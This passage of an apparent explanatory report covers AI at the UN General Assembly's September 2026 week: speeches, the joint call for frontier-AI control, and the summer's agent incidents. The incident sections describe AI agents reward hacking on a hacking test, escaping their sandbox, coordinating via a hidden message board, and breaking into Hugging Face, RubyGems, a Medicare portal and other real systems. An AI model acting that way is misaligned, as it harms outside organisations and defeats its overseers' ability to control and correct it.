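# AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week, September 2026

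## The UN's September meetings and the AI incidents that preceded them

Each September, heads of state, heads of government and ministers travel to New York for the opening of a new session of the United Nations General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a seat. The UN calls this gathering the high-level week. The main event is the general debate, a series of national speeches in the Assembly hall. According to the UN's official programme, *General Assembly High-level Week 2026*, the 2026 week ran from 18 to 28 September and the general debate from 22 to 28 September.

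The eight main events on that programme dealt with subjects such as climate, pandemics, sea-level rise and nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence had no meeting of its own, but it still became one of the main topics of the week, and 128 of the 194 delegations spoke about it. France brought the heads of AI companies before the Security Council, the 15-member UN body responsible for peace and security. About twenty countries and the European Commission called for control of the most advanced AI models. At the same time, in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a line of communication for AI incidents.

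The main dates were these:

- About 21 to 22 September: "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" appears, a joint call begun by the leaders of Finland and Norway.
- 22 to 28 September: national delegations speak in the general debate.
- 23 September: the Security Council, with France in the chair, holds its briefing on AI. On the same day Australia's prime minister, in New York, discloses that an AI agent has broken into a government website.
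- 23 to 25 September: China's president, Xi Jinping, makes a state visit to Washington.
- 25 September: the White House publishes a fact sheet on the visit.

Xi did not go on to New York. He sent a vice president, which some diplomats took as a snub, according to *World leaders meet at UN as their planet grapples with war, division* (2026), an Associated Press preview published by AsiaOne. The leaders of Russia and India also stayed away. The two leading AI powers therefore dealt with each other outside the UN, while most other governments made their case at the meetings.

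### What each forum can produce

These events carry very different legal weight. The UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, lets the General Assembly discuss almost anything and recommend action to states. Only the Security Council can order all member states to act.

| Output | Who has to agree | Whether it binds anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Speech in the general debate | The speaker's own government | No. The Assembly votes on nothing during the debate. |
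| Joint statement by some states | The states that sign | Not in law. Signatories make a political promise. |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of the states voting, or two thirds on important questions | Not on policy, where it is a recommendation. It does bind on the UN's budget and internal affairs. |
| Security Council briefing | Nobody, on substance | No. Invited speakers inform the Council and its members respond. |
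| Council presidential statement | All 15 Council members, by consensus | Generally not. It records a common position. |
| Council resolution | Nine of the 15 members, with no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States | Yes, on every UN member, wherever the Council decides something and does not merely recommend it. |

Whether part of a Council resolution is binding depends largely on its wording. Article 25 of the Charter obliges member states to do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but they are free to decline what it "encourages" them to do, and a single resolution can contain both. Before imposing sanctions or other coercive measures, the Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39.

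The Assembly has limited power over money. It sets each member's share of the budget, and a state that falls too far behind on its payments can lose its vote. The United States paid US$725 million of its dues shortly before the 2026 week, and AsiaOne reported that this was enough to keep its vote.

Even a binding UN resolution would affect an AI company only indirectly, because the Charter places duties on states, and each state would have to apply its own law to the companies on its territory. The AI events in New York in September 2026 consisted of speeches, a joint statement and a briefing, none of which creates a legal duty for a government or a company. The fact sheet from Washington is one government's account of a visit and is not binding either.

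### Frontier AI, agents and loss of control

"Frontier AI" means the most capable AI models at a given time, so a rule for frontier AI written in one year may cover different models the next.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as running code or using websites. Its mistakes can go beyond the bad answers a chatbot gives and result in a deleted file or a break-in at another company. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence but does not make rules, has written a brief on agents.

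"Loss of control" means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. People use the phrase for anything from one agent ignoring an instruction to a system that nobody can switch off, and speakers at the UN did not always make clear which they meant. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, though governments had no agreed international definition of the term in September 2026.

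### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Several of the incidents that speakers had in mind began as tests. To decide which safeguards a model needs, developers measure how well it can break into computers before they release it. They give the model a practice target and ask it to retrieve hidden information. They also switch off protections that the public version has, since these would mask what the model can do. Such tests are safe only while the test environment, often called a sandbox, has no connection to the outside world.

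Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, published the first account of the July break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out, from beginning to end, an intrusion into part of the company's production systems. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, which are the passwords and keys that services use to identify themselves. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

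Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which had been taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. An internal research model, never meant for release, had done most of the damage. OpenAI had intended to keep its agents offline and separate from one another, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and then searched other companies' systems for the test answers. At Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI.

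The most widely repeated figure was Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions over five days. Stanciuc (2026) repeated it in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* on the day of the Council's briefing. Most of those actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported from Hugging Face's own analysis in July. Hugging Face was concerned that an agent can try many more routes than earlier attackers could, and can replace a failed route much faster.

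The agents' motive, if that word applies, was to score well on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks mentioned on the agents' improvised message board. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat had become more frequent during one of the training runs used to produce the research model, and that the training had rewarded them. Some agents refused to take part after finding the board, but too few to stop the rest.

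OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. But about eight weeks earlier, in late May, one of its internal teams had noticed message-board activity and internet access that was forbidden. The people who dealt with a related security problem at the start of July were unaware of the significance of this. Fortune (2026) reported in August that when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

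By the definition given above, this was at most a partial loss of control. OpenAI's staff could stop the agents and began to do so on 19 July, after a security alert. Until then, they had not understood what the agents were doing. When they rebuilt the affected system in early July, they deleted the message board without knowing what it was, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It also wrote that its monitoring software, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate comes from applying a monitor to past events, and a monitor that catches a familiar attack may still miss a new one.

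### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of its own hacking tests. The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three break-ins. It notified its testing partner and the three affected organisations on 27 July, and disclosed the break-ins publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In all three, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

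Anthropic considered the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious of the three. The model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, took credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into another business's application. The model stopped after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning.

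The earliest of these three cases dated from April, more than three months before anyone outside heard of it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions on their own.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The first search had missed the relevant records. A much wider scan of roughly 481 million records found no other case as severe.

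Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had rerun parts of the records with altered evidence, and it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and that their interpretation of what they found was biased towards continuing. In the Mythos 5 case, stronger hints that the network was real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was conclusive.

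The change could affect what governments might want to do, because better-sealed tests would be enough only if an open connection had been the whole problem. If the models' own conduct contributed, it could recur in other settings. Anthropic considers that unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. It found no coordination between agents in these cases and no attempt to hide what they had done, unlike in the events at Hugging Face. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, two newer Claude models still took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

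The count of four excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the incident as a separate matter.

### The cases that surfaced in September

In the weeks before the leaders met, outsiders twice revealed incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed. Earlier in the year, a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune on 7 September that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

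The other case concerned RubyGems, the service through which programmers in the Ruby language share code. On 11 September three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, published evidence that OpenAI's agents had flooded it four months earlier. According to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), the agents submitted more than 2,000 software packages on 11 and 12 May, RubyGems closed new registrations for four days, and smaller batches followed in late May and in June. The agents were using the service as an indirect way to collect already public documents from British local councils. They also ran code on documentation servers and tried to steal users' access keys, but it is not clear whether they got any.

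The researchers called their evidence circumstantial. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and the files that the agents fetched overlapped with those from an earlier incident. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved and described the tasks as benign. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the software developer Willison (2026) highlighted the researchers' statement that OpenAI had never told RubyGems about the attack. He wrote that either the company still could not find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face affair, or it had found it and decided to stay silent, and he thought both were bad.

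The Australian case became public during the high-level week, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 23 September New York time (24 September in Australia) that an OpenAI agent had entered a portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The government said the agent had obtained no personal information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026). Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had opened non-public files as well as public ones.

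Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the files were "not particularly sensitive" and not strongly protected, but he was troubled that the agent had bypassed the protections without anyone asking it to. He said it was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's computer systems.

Press accounts disagree about the date of the intrusion. The Associated Press gave 18 July, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives 18 June, both citing Albanese. Coker also places it in June. June is more likely, since EconoTimes counted nearly three months between the intrusion and OpenAI's notice to the government on 10 September.

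That notice was an email to a department's generic address. Albanese raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 September. They spoke by telephone according to the Associated Press, but face to face according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI ‘agent’ hacked Australian public health service website* (2026). Albanese told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" and that how it had given notice was unacceptable. OpenAI replied that its models "took actions we did not intend". A week earlier it had introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour.

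The government had also been slow. Thirteen days passed between the email and Albanese's announcement, and officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later used emails and text messages to show delays in Canberra. The inquiry Albanese announced is to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies failed to detect the intrusion.

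### The calls to slow down

By the time the Security Council met, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had each called for slower AI development and for talks between the United States and China on guardrails, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Both companies continued to develop more advanced models. Their written positions by then were more specific than these calls and differed from each other.

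OpenAI said it had acted on its own after the Hugging Face incident, pausing reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release and moving staff to security and safety work. By late August some research was slowly resuming, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until smaller runs had produced better evidence about how the models behave. OpenAI also accepted a general principle of "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep safeguards ahead of the risks, with the company itself deciding when pacing is needed.

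In its September assessment, Anthropic backed "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", so that research on safety and security can keep ahead of what the models can do. This implies that several developers would slow down together and that others could check whether they had. The argument for acting together is that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival. Stanciuc described this as the laboratories' argument that they are trapped in a race with each other, and another of the Council's invited speakers disputed it.

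Neither formula includes a speed, a date or a body to do the checking. A slowdown that included Chinese developers would also require the US and Chinese governments to cooperate. ABC News noted that President Donald Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax". Altman was due to address the Council in person on 23 September and to attend the White House state dinner for Xi the following evening.

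## What leaders said about AI in the General Assembly's general debate

At the close of the general debate on 28 September, General Assembly President Khalilur Rahman said that 128 of the 194 delegations had raised AI in their speeches. He said only five had done so four years earlier. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), a reprint of the UN's news report.

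The 128 delegations were 66 percent of the 194 that spoke. That total is larger than the UN's membership of 193 because others, such as the European Union and Palestine, also address the Assembly. The five from 2022 would be less than 3 percent if about as many delegations spoke that year as in 2025, when Rahman's predecessor counted 189 member states (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). Rahman counted 113 heads of state and government among the 2026 speakers, so even if all 81 other speakers raised AI, at least 47 heads of state or government did too.

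Starting from 2022 makes the rise look more sudden than it was. Leaders spoke that September about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so almost any later year would have given a higher starting figure. By September 2025, PBS's *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025) described AI as "joining the list" of big global problems facing leaders. Digital policy specialists had enough material that year for daily reports and a linguistic analysis, collected in dig.watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* (2025). Rahman's comparison has figures only for 2022 and 2026, so it cannot separate the effect of the summer's incidents from a rise that had already begun.

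A count of mentions also gives a passing sentence the same weight as half a speech, and an opponent of regulation the same weight as a supporter. Neither Global Issues nor Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reported how Rahman's office decided what counted as raising AI. It is unclear whether a remark about "digital technology" was enough, or whether a speech about drought counted as one about climate change. Rahman also had an interest in the subject, having listed AI and digital governance among his priorities when he opened the session on 8 September, according to Global Issues' *‘This is not 1945’* (2026). Still, the gap between five and 128 is too large for a change of method to explain. The figure is good evidence that most governments, including many with no AI industry, now think AI worth some of their speaking time, though finding out what they wanted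 done about it requires reading the speeches.

### Guterres's last opening address

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, whose second term ends on 31 December, spoke first on 22 September. At a press conference six days earlier, he had named three existential threats: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Nearly half of his remarks there dealt with AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" and said that voluntary pauses in development would fail if only a few countries took part.

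The UN Secretary-General described two transfers of power to the General Assembly, one from governments to a handful of companies and individuals and another from humans to machines, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). "The danger is technology without accountability," he said. He reminded the leaders that Cold War rivals had managed to deal with shared existential risks and urged today's AI rivals to do the same.

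Guterres asked the countries that lead in AI to share information about new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards, Slodkowski (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*. He also asked governments to create the conditions for "responsible pacing" of AI, close to the phrase that OpenAI and Anthropic had been using, and to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He said that "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, "must have no place in our future".

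Guterres has given such warnings for years. *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a timeline by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), begins with his 2017 speech to the Assembly, which raised AI's possible effects on jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies". The call for pacing dates from 2026, when some developers had also begun to ask for it.

His requests depended above all on the United States and China. Xi Jinping was not in the hall, and Slodkowski also listed the leaders of South Africa and Germany among those who stayed away. Trump was there and answered him within the hour.

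### Trump and "super intelligence"

Trump told the Assembly that US government documents would from now on call the technology "super intelligence", and said he hoped the rest of the world would follow. The word "artificial", he said, "makes it sound fake". He had been testing names for some days. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence.

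Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence", could cause confusion in negotiations. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system that outperforms the best humans at almost everything, which is the kind of system that most worries people concerned about loss of control. Trump's usage also covers simple systems such as spam filters. A diplomat negotiating a text with the United States would have to ask whether the term in a given clause meant all AI or only the most powerful models. Other leaders who spoke after Trump that day kept to "artificial intelligence", according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026).

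Trump refused any international supervision of AI and called the idea a "globalist scheme" (RTL Today, *'Globalist scheme'*, 2026). His main reasons were economics and rivalry with China. He would not stifle something he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and he claimed a large lead over China and said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) attributed that last quotation to Fox News alone and warned that published transcriptions of the speech differed in places.

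Trump also compared people who warn about AI to people who warned about global warming, who he said had predicted that everyone would be dead in 12 years. Borenstein checked this and found that the 2018 UN report Trump had in mind gave about 12 years until the world passed 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming, and did not predict that everyone would die. The analogy would be weak even if Trump had described the report correctly, because a failed climate forecast is not evidence about AI agents, and the summer's break-ins had already happened.

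Trump's speech did leave room for some control of AI. He said that "we have to be careful" with the technology and that US law enforcement agencies would rein in the sector if needed, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). He objected to other countries having a say, but that did not rule out agreements with a single government, and three days later the White House published one with China. Australia's experience with OpenAI shows, though, that third countries can't be sure US enforcement will protect them.

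Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, criticised both men. He told Borenstein that one "turns it into a science-fiction movie" and the other "turns it into a nonissue", and that the useful debate is about which mechanisms provide control. His criticism is fair to Guterres's lines about killer robots but less fair to the rest of the speech, since joint testing and the sharing of safety information are mechanisms, though Guterres did not say who would run them.

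### Macron, Costa and other Europeans

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said every region should develop its own computing power, large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and AI industry. Each should also be able to audit the models it relies on, without having to trust "a handful of private actors", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also called for international cooperation on AI in space, defence and cybersecurity, and Borenstein quoted him on the need to protect children.

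Macron's two main demands support each other up to a point. In an audit, people who did not build a model examine what it can do and how it behaves. They need specialists, computers to run the tests, and access to the model, either with the developer's consent or by law. A region with no computing power of its own would have to rely on the developer's word for much of this. But Macron also acknowledged that a race to build frontier models is under way and said that France intends to take part. If several regions do the same, any later agreement to slow down will need the consent of more parties, and there will be more places where a test can go wrong.

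António Costa, the president of the European Council, spoke for the EU on 24 September. The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026) reported his view that AI governance should be "accountable, transparent and regulated" and that regulation cannot be left to a few major companies. He wanted the UN to play a "central role" in setting global standards, and pointed to the existing Global Digital Compact of 2024 and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance rather than to a new agency. His position on who should make the rules was nearly the opposite of Trump's, and he was less specific than Macron about what the rules should require.

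Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, one of the two leaders behind the joint call on frontier AI, told the Assembly, "We can compete, cooperate or slow down." He preferred cooperation. His list treats slowing down as an alternative to cooperating, though Guterres and the AI companies had both argued that a slowdown works only if the parties cooperate on it. The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke about AI outside the hall, to a meeting of business leaders. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" and said that "AI for good" would be the main focus when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

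### Brazil, South Korea and the argument over who has a voice

Brazil traditionally opens the list of national speakers, so Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva spoke before Trump. He accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said that leaving large technology companies and AI unregulated would be "an unforgivable historical omission". Lula held the companies in the race responsible for it, while the AI laboratories describe themselves as trapped in it.

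South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said AI could drive new prosperity but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". He announced that South Korea would set up a global AI hub with international organisations, development banks, companies and universities, to apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and food security. The development banks are important to the plan because they can lend money for data centres and training. Xinhua's account included no budget or opening date for the hub.

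Several other leaders from Africa, Latin America and island states spoke on 24 September about who gets a say in international decisions, though their remarks were about the UN as a whole, not AI in particular. *UNGA speakers call for upholding UN-centered multilateralism* (Reilly, 2026) reported that Zimbabwe's president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, called multilateralism "a crucial equalizer" that gives all states an equal voice. Bassirou Diomaye Faye of Senegal asked for a stronger and more representative UN. Irfaan Ali of Guyana wanted permanent seats on the Security Council for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Azali Assoumani of Comoros, an island state off East Africa, asked the UN's next leadership to renew the organisation's credibility. Reilly was writing for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has reason to give such remarks prominence because China's government likes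 to present itself as a defender of the UN against the United States.

These speeches are still relevant to AI because the choice of forum determines who takes part. Talks between two governments in Washington exclude all others. In the General Assembly, Zimbabwe and the United States each have one vote. The UN body that held a formal meeting on AI that week was the Security Council, where no African or Latin American state has a permanent seat. Rahman called Africa's exclusion an injustice in his closing remarks.

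### What they asked for

Leaders made four kinds of request: control of dangerous AI systems, access to computing power and skills, national or regional sovereignty over AI, and limits on weapons. Guterres and Trump each made two of these, and Macron touched on all four. The table lists each speaker's main demands. A dash does not mean the speaker opposed the idea.

| Speaker | Control of AI systems | Access | Sovereignty | Weapons |
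|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres (UN) | Shared safety information, joint testing, responsible pacing | – | – | No "killer robots"; no machine decisions over life and death |
| Trump (United States) | By US law enforcement, if needed | – | No international control | – |
| Macron (France) | Independent audits of models | Computing power in every region | Regional models and industries | Cooperation on AI in defence |
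| Costa (EU) | Global standards, with a central role for the UN | – | – | – |
| Stubb (Finland) | Strong controls, with humans in charge | – | – | – |
| Lula (Brazil) | Regulation of AI and large technology companies | – | – | – |
| Lee (South Korea) | – | A global hub for shared problems | – | – |

"Control" means different things in that column. Guterres and Stubb were concerned mainly with what a system might do, and Lula with what a company might do. An audit could address either concern. A rule that keeps agents inside a sealed test environment would address the concern about systems without weakening the companies' market position, while a rule against monopolies would weaken that position without addressing the concern about systems.

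Trump and Macron differed even more sharply on sovereignty. Trump took it to mean that a country in the lead should be free of outside interference, while Macron took it to mean that countries behind the leader should not have to depend on it. Both would resist foreign control of their AI, but Macron's version requires other regions to catch up with the United States, which Trump said he wanted to prevent. Leaders on either side could have agreed with a statement that Rahman quoted in his summing-up, from a speaker whom the UN's report did not name: "No machine possesses democratic legitimacy. No algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility."

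### Safety first or access first

Almost no speakers argued against making AI safe or sharing its benefits. They disagreed about which should come first when money and negotiating time were short, and whether one could wait for the other.

Those who put safety first can point to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, RubyGems and the Australian government without their consent. Such harm reaches people who never used the product and countries that have no AI industry, and a poorer state may have fewer specialists to notice a break-in. On this view, safety rules for the leading developers protect everyone, and waiting until access is more equal means regulating more capable systems. Supporters can also raise the issue of consent, as Guterres did in July when he told governments in Geneva that an experiment was under way on their societies "without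 a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, 2026).

Those who put access first point to the harm of going without AI, which could improve health care, education and productivity, especially in the least developed countries. Dig.watch's *Digital on Day 6 of UNGA80* had already identified the same potential benefits as a theme of the 2025 speeches. A country without the technology still bears some of its risks but gets few of the gains. A slowdown agreed now could also leave frontier models with the companies and countries that already have them, while the rest receive only a promise. And a state with no computing power or trained staff cannot check whether a safety rule is working. On this view, safety depends partly on access, which was also Macron's reason for wanting the capacity to audit.

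Whether wider access to AI conflicts with a slowdown by the leading developers depends on what access means. A clinic that uses AI to read X-rays, or a farm service that forecasts crop disease, seldom needs the most advanced model, so Lee's hub could go ahead during a slowdown. The two goals do conflict when access means the ability to build frontier models. Each additional developer reduces dependence on the present few but is also another party whose conduct somebody has to verify. Macron wanted more builders and closer cooperation in the most sensitive fields, which could work if the cooperation arrives in time.

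Rahman himself leaned towards access but did not dismiss safety. He said AI governance should be human-centred, inclusive and attentive to the needs of developing countries, and should prevent a new divide in which a few countries and companies control the technology. Trump's position fits neither camp, because he put growth and an American lead first. If AI is a contest that one side "wins", countries that hope to share in the result have no obvious place in it.

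### Partners for Multilateralism

During the same week the EU and a group of other countries launched Partners for Multilateralism, an initiative to reform the UN and other global institutions. Costa announced it with Lula, President William Ruto of Kenya and Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada, according to Diário de Notícias' *António Costa e líderes do Brasil, Canadá e Quénia lançam iniciativa*. Australia and Barbados also took part. Costa had told the Assembly that no country could deal alone with problems such as fragile supply chains or financial instability. The European Council's *UN General Assembly, New York* (2026) said that the EU would work with all who share its commitment to multilateralism and international law.

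The Portuguese newspaper lists AI among the pressures that make the reform necessary, alongside armed conflict, the climate emergency and financial risks. The group is therefore more a possible source of votes for AI rules at the UN than an AI project. It brings together governments that stressed different things in the hall. Lula, for example, attacked technology companies, while Costa called for global standards. Neither the United States nor China was among the four that announced the group. It could get a recommendation through the General Assembly without them, but it could not make American or Chinese developers follow it.

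On 1 October the Assembly's work moved to its six main committees, where diplomats negotiate resolutions on subjects including disarmament and international security. Whoever succeeds Guterres on 1 January 2027 will inherit his requests on AI. When Guterres gave his speech, the Security Council had held three informal polls, and none of the eight candidates had a clear lead.

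## The joint call for control of frontier AI models

On 21 September, the day before the general debate opened, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a short appeal about the most capable AI models. They want companies to test these models before release and to let outsiders evaluate them. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed the appeal by the time it appeared, but nobody had signed for the United States or China.

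### How the call began

Warnings from AI executives prompted Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, to act. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), which carried the interview on 16 September, named Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI among those who had spoken out. The week before, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had written that he thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow down. Støre said he was in close contact with foreign colleagues about a political response and would take the matter to New York.

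One of those colleagues was Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that he texted Carney and got an answer within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) also reported that Carney was discussing AI regulation with Emmanuel Macron at about the same time, on the French islands of Saint Pierre and Miquelon off Newfoundland. A text with 22 names under it was published just five days after Støre's interview. That speed probably helps explain why the text is so short and general.

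The two sponsors gave slightly different reasons. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, stressed cooperation. The Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists his choices as compete, cooperate or withdraw. When he later addressed the General Assembly, the last option was "slow down", which contrasts less clearly with cooperation. In the press release, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The signatories of the call warn that development could outpace the management of risks, but they do not ask anyone to slow down.

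In that respect the governments asked for less than some of the companies had. Hallas (2026) noted in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the call echoed Anthropic's proposal for a global body. OpenAI had made a similar proposal in June. Gizmodo reported that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". A company risks little by proposing a body that does not exist, and the governments may have left out any mention of slowing down to get more signatures.

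### Who signed, and why the counts differ

The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists these people:

| Region | Signatories at launch |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Denmark (Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen), Estonia (Prime Minister Kristen Michal), Finland (President Alexander Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo), Iceland (Prime Minister Kristrún Frostadóttir), Latvia (President Edgars Rinkēvičs), Norway (Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre) |
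| Rest of Europe and Türkiye | Germany (Chancellor Friedrich Merz), Ireland (Prime Minister Micheál Martin), Moldova (President Maia Sandu), the Netherlands (Prime Minister Rob Jetten), Spain (Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez), Türkiye (Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan), European Commission (President Ursula von der Leyen) |
| Gulf and Central Asia | Bahrain (Foreign Minister Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani), Kazakhstan (President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev), United Arab Emirates (Deputy Prime Minister and Foreign Minister Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan) |
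| Africa | Kenya (President William Ruto), South Africa (President Cyril Ramaphosa) |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese), Singapore (Prime Minister Lawrence Wong) |
| North America | Canada (Prime Minister Mark Carney) |

The joint call had 22 signatories at launch. Two were from Finland and von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the number of countries was 20, as the Finnish presidency and Hallas both reported.

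The figure of 21 comes from coverage the following day, when the Dutch government published the statement on its website. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The most likely explanation is that this count left out von der Leyen and treated every other name on the list as a country, which counts Finland twice, though another country could have joined overnight. Counting von der Leyen as a country too gives 22. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) has 21 in its headline and 22 in its web address. Agence France-Presse wrote "more than 20 countries" in a report that The Jakarta Post published as *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

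Von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and for that institution alone, so "the EU" is also too broad a description of her signature. Only eight of the 27 member states signed for themselves: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain.

Stanciuc named the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as the most important countries that did not sign. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council signed. No country in Latin America or the Caribbean did either, although Brazil's president attacked unregulated AI from the Assembly's podium the next day. Merz and Ramaphosa signed even though they did not go to New York.

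No signatory hosts a developer of frontier models in the strict sense. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as three of the most powerful AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned. Two of the smaller laboratories Chan listed are in signatory countries, Cohere in Canada and Black Forest Labs in Germany. The others are in France, Italy, Japan and Britain, which did not sign. The United Arab Emirates has its own Falcon models, but they too are behind the leaders.

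The signatories therefore have little direct power over how companies build frontier models, but more over where companies can sell them. The EU's AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models, wherever they are based, to evaluate those models and report serious incidents to the Commission. A company can avoid that obligation only by keeping a model off the European market, which would be costly for a commercial product but would cost nothing for a model the company uses only internally.

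### What the signatories want from companies

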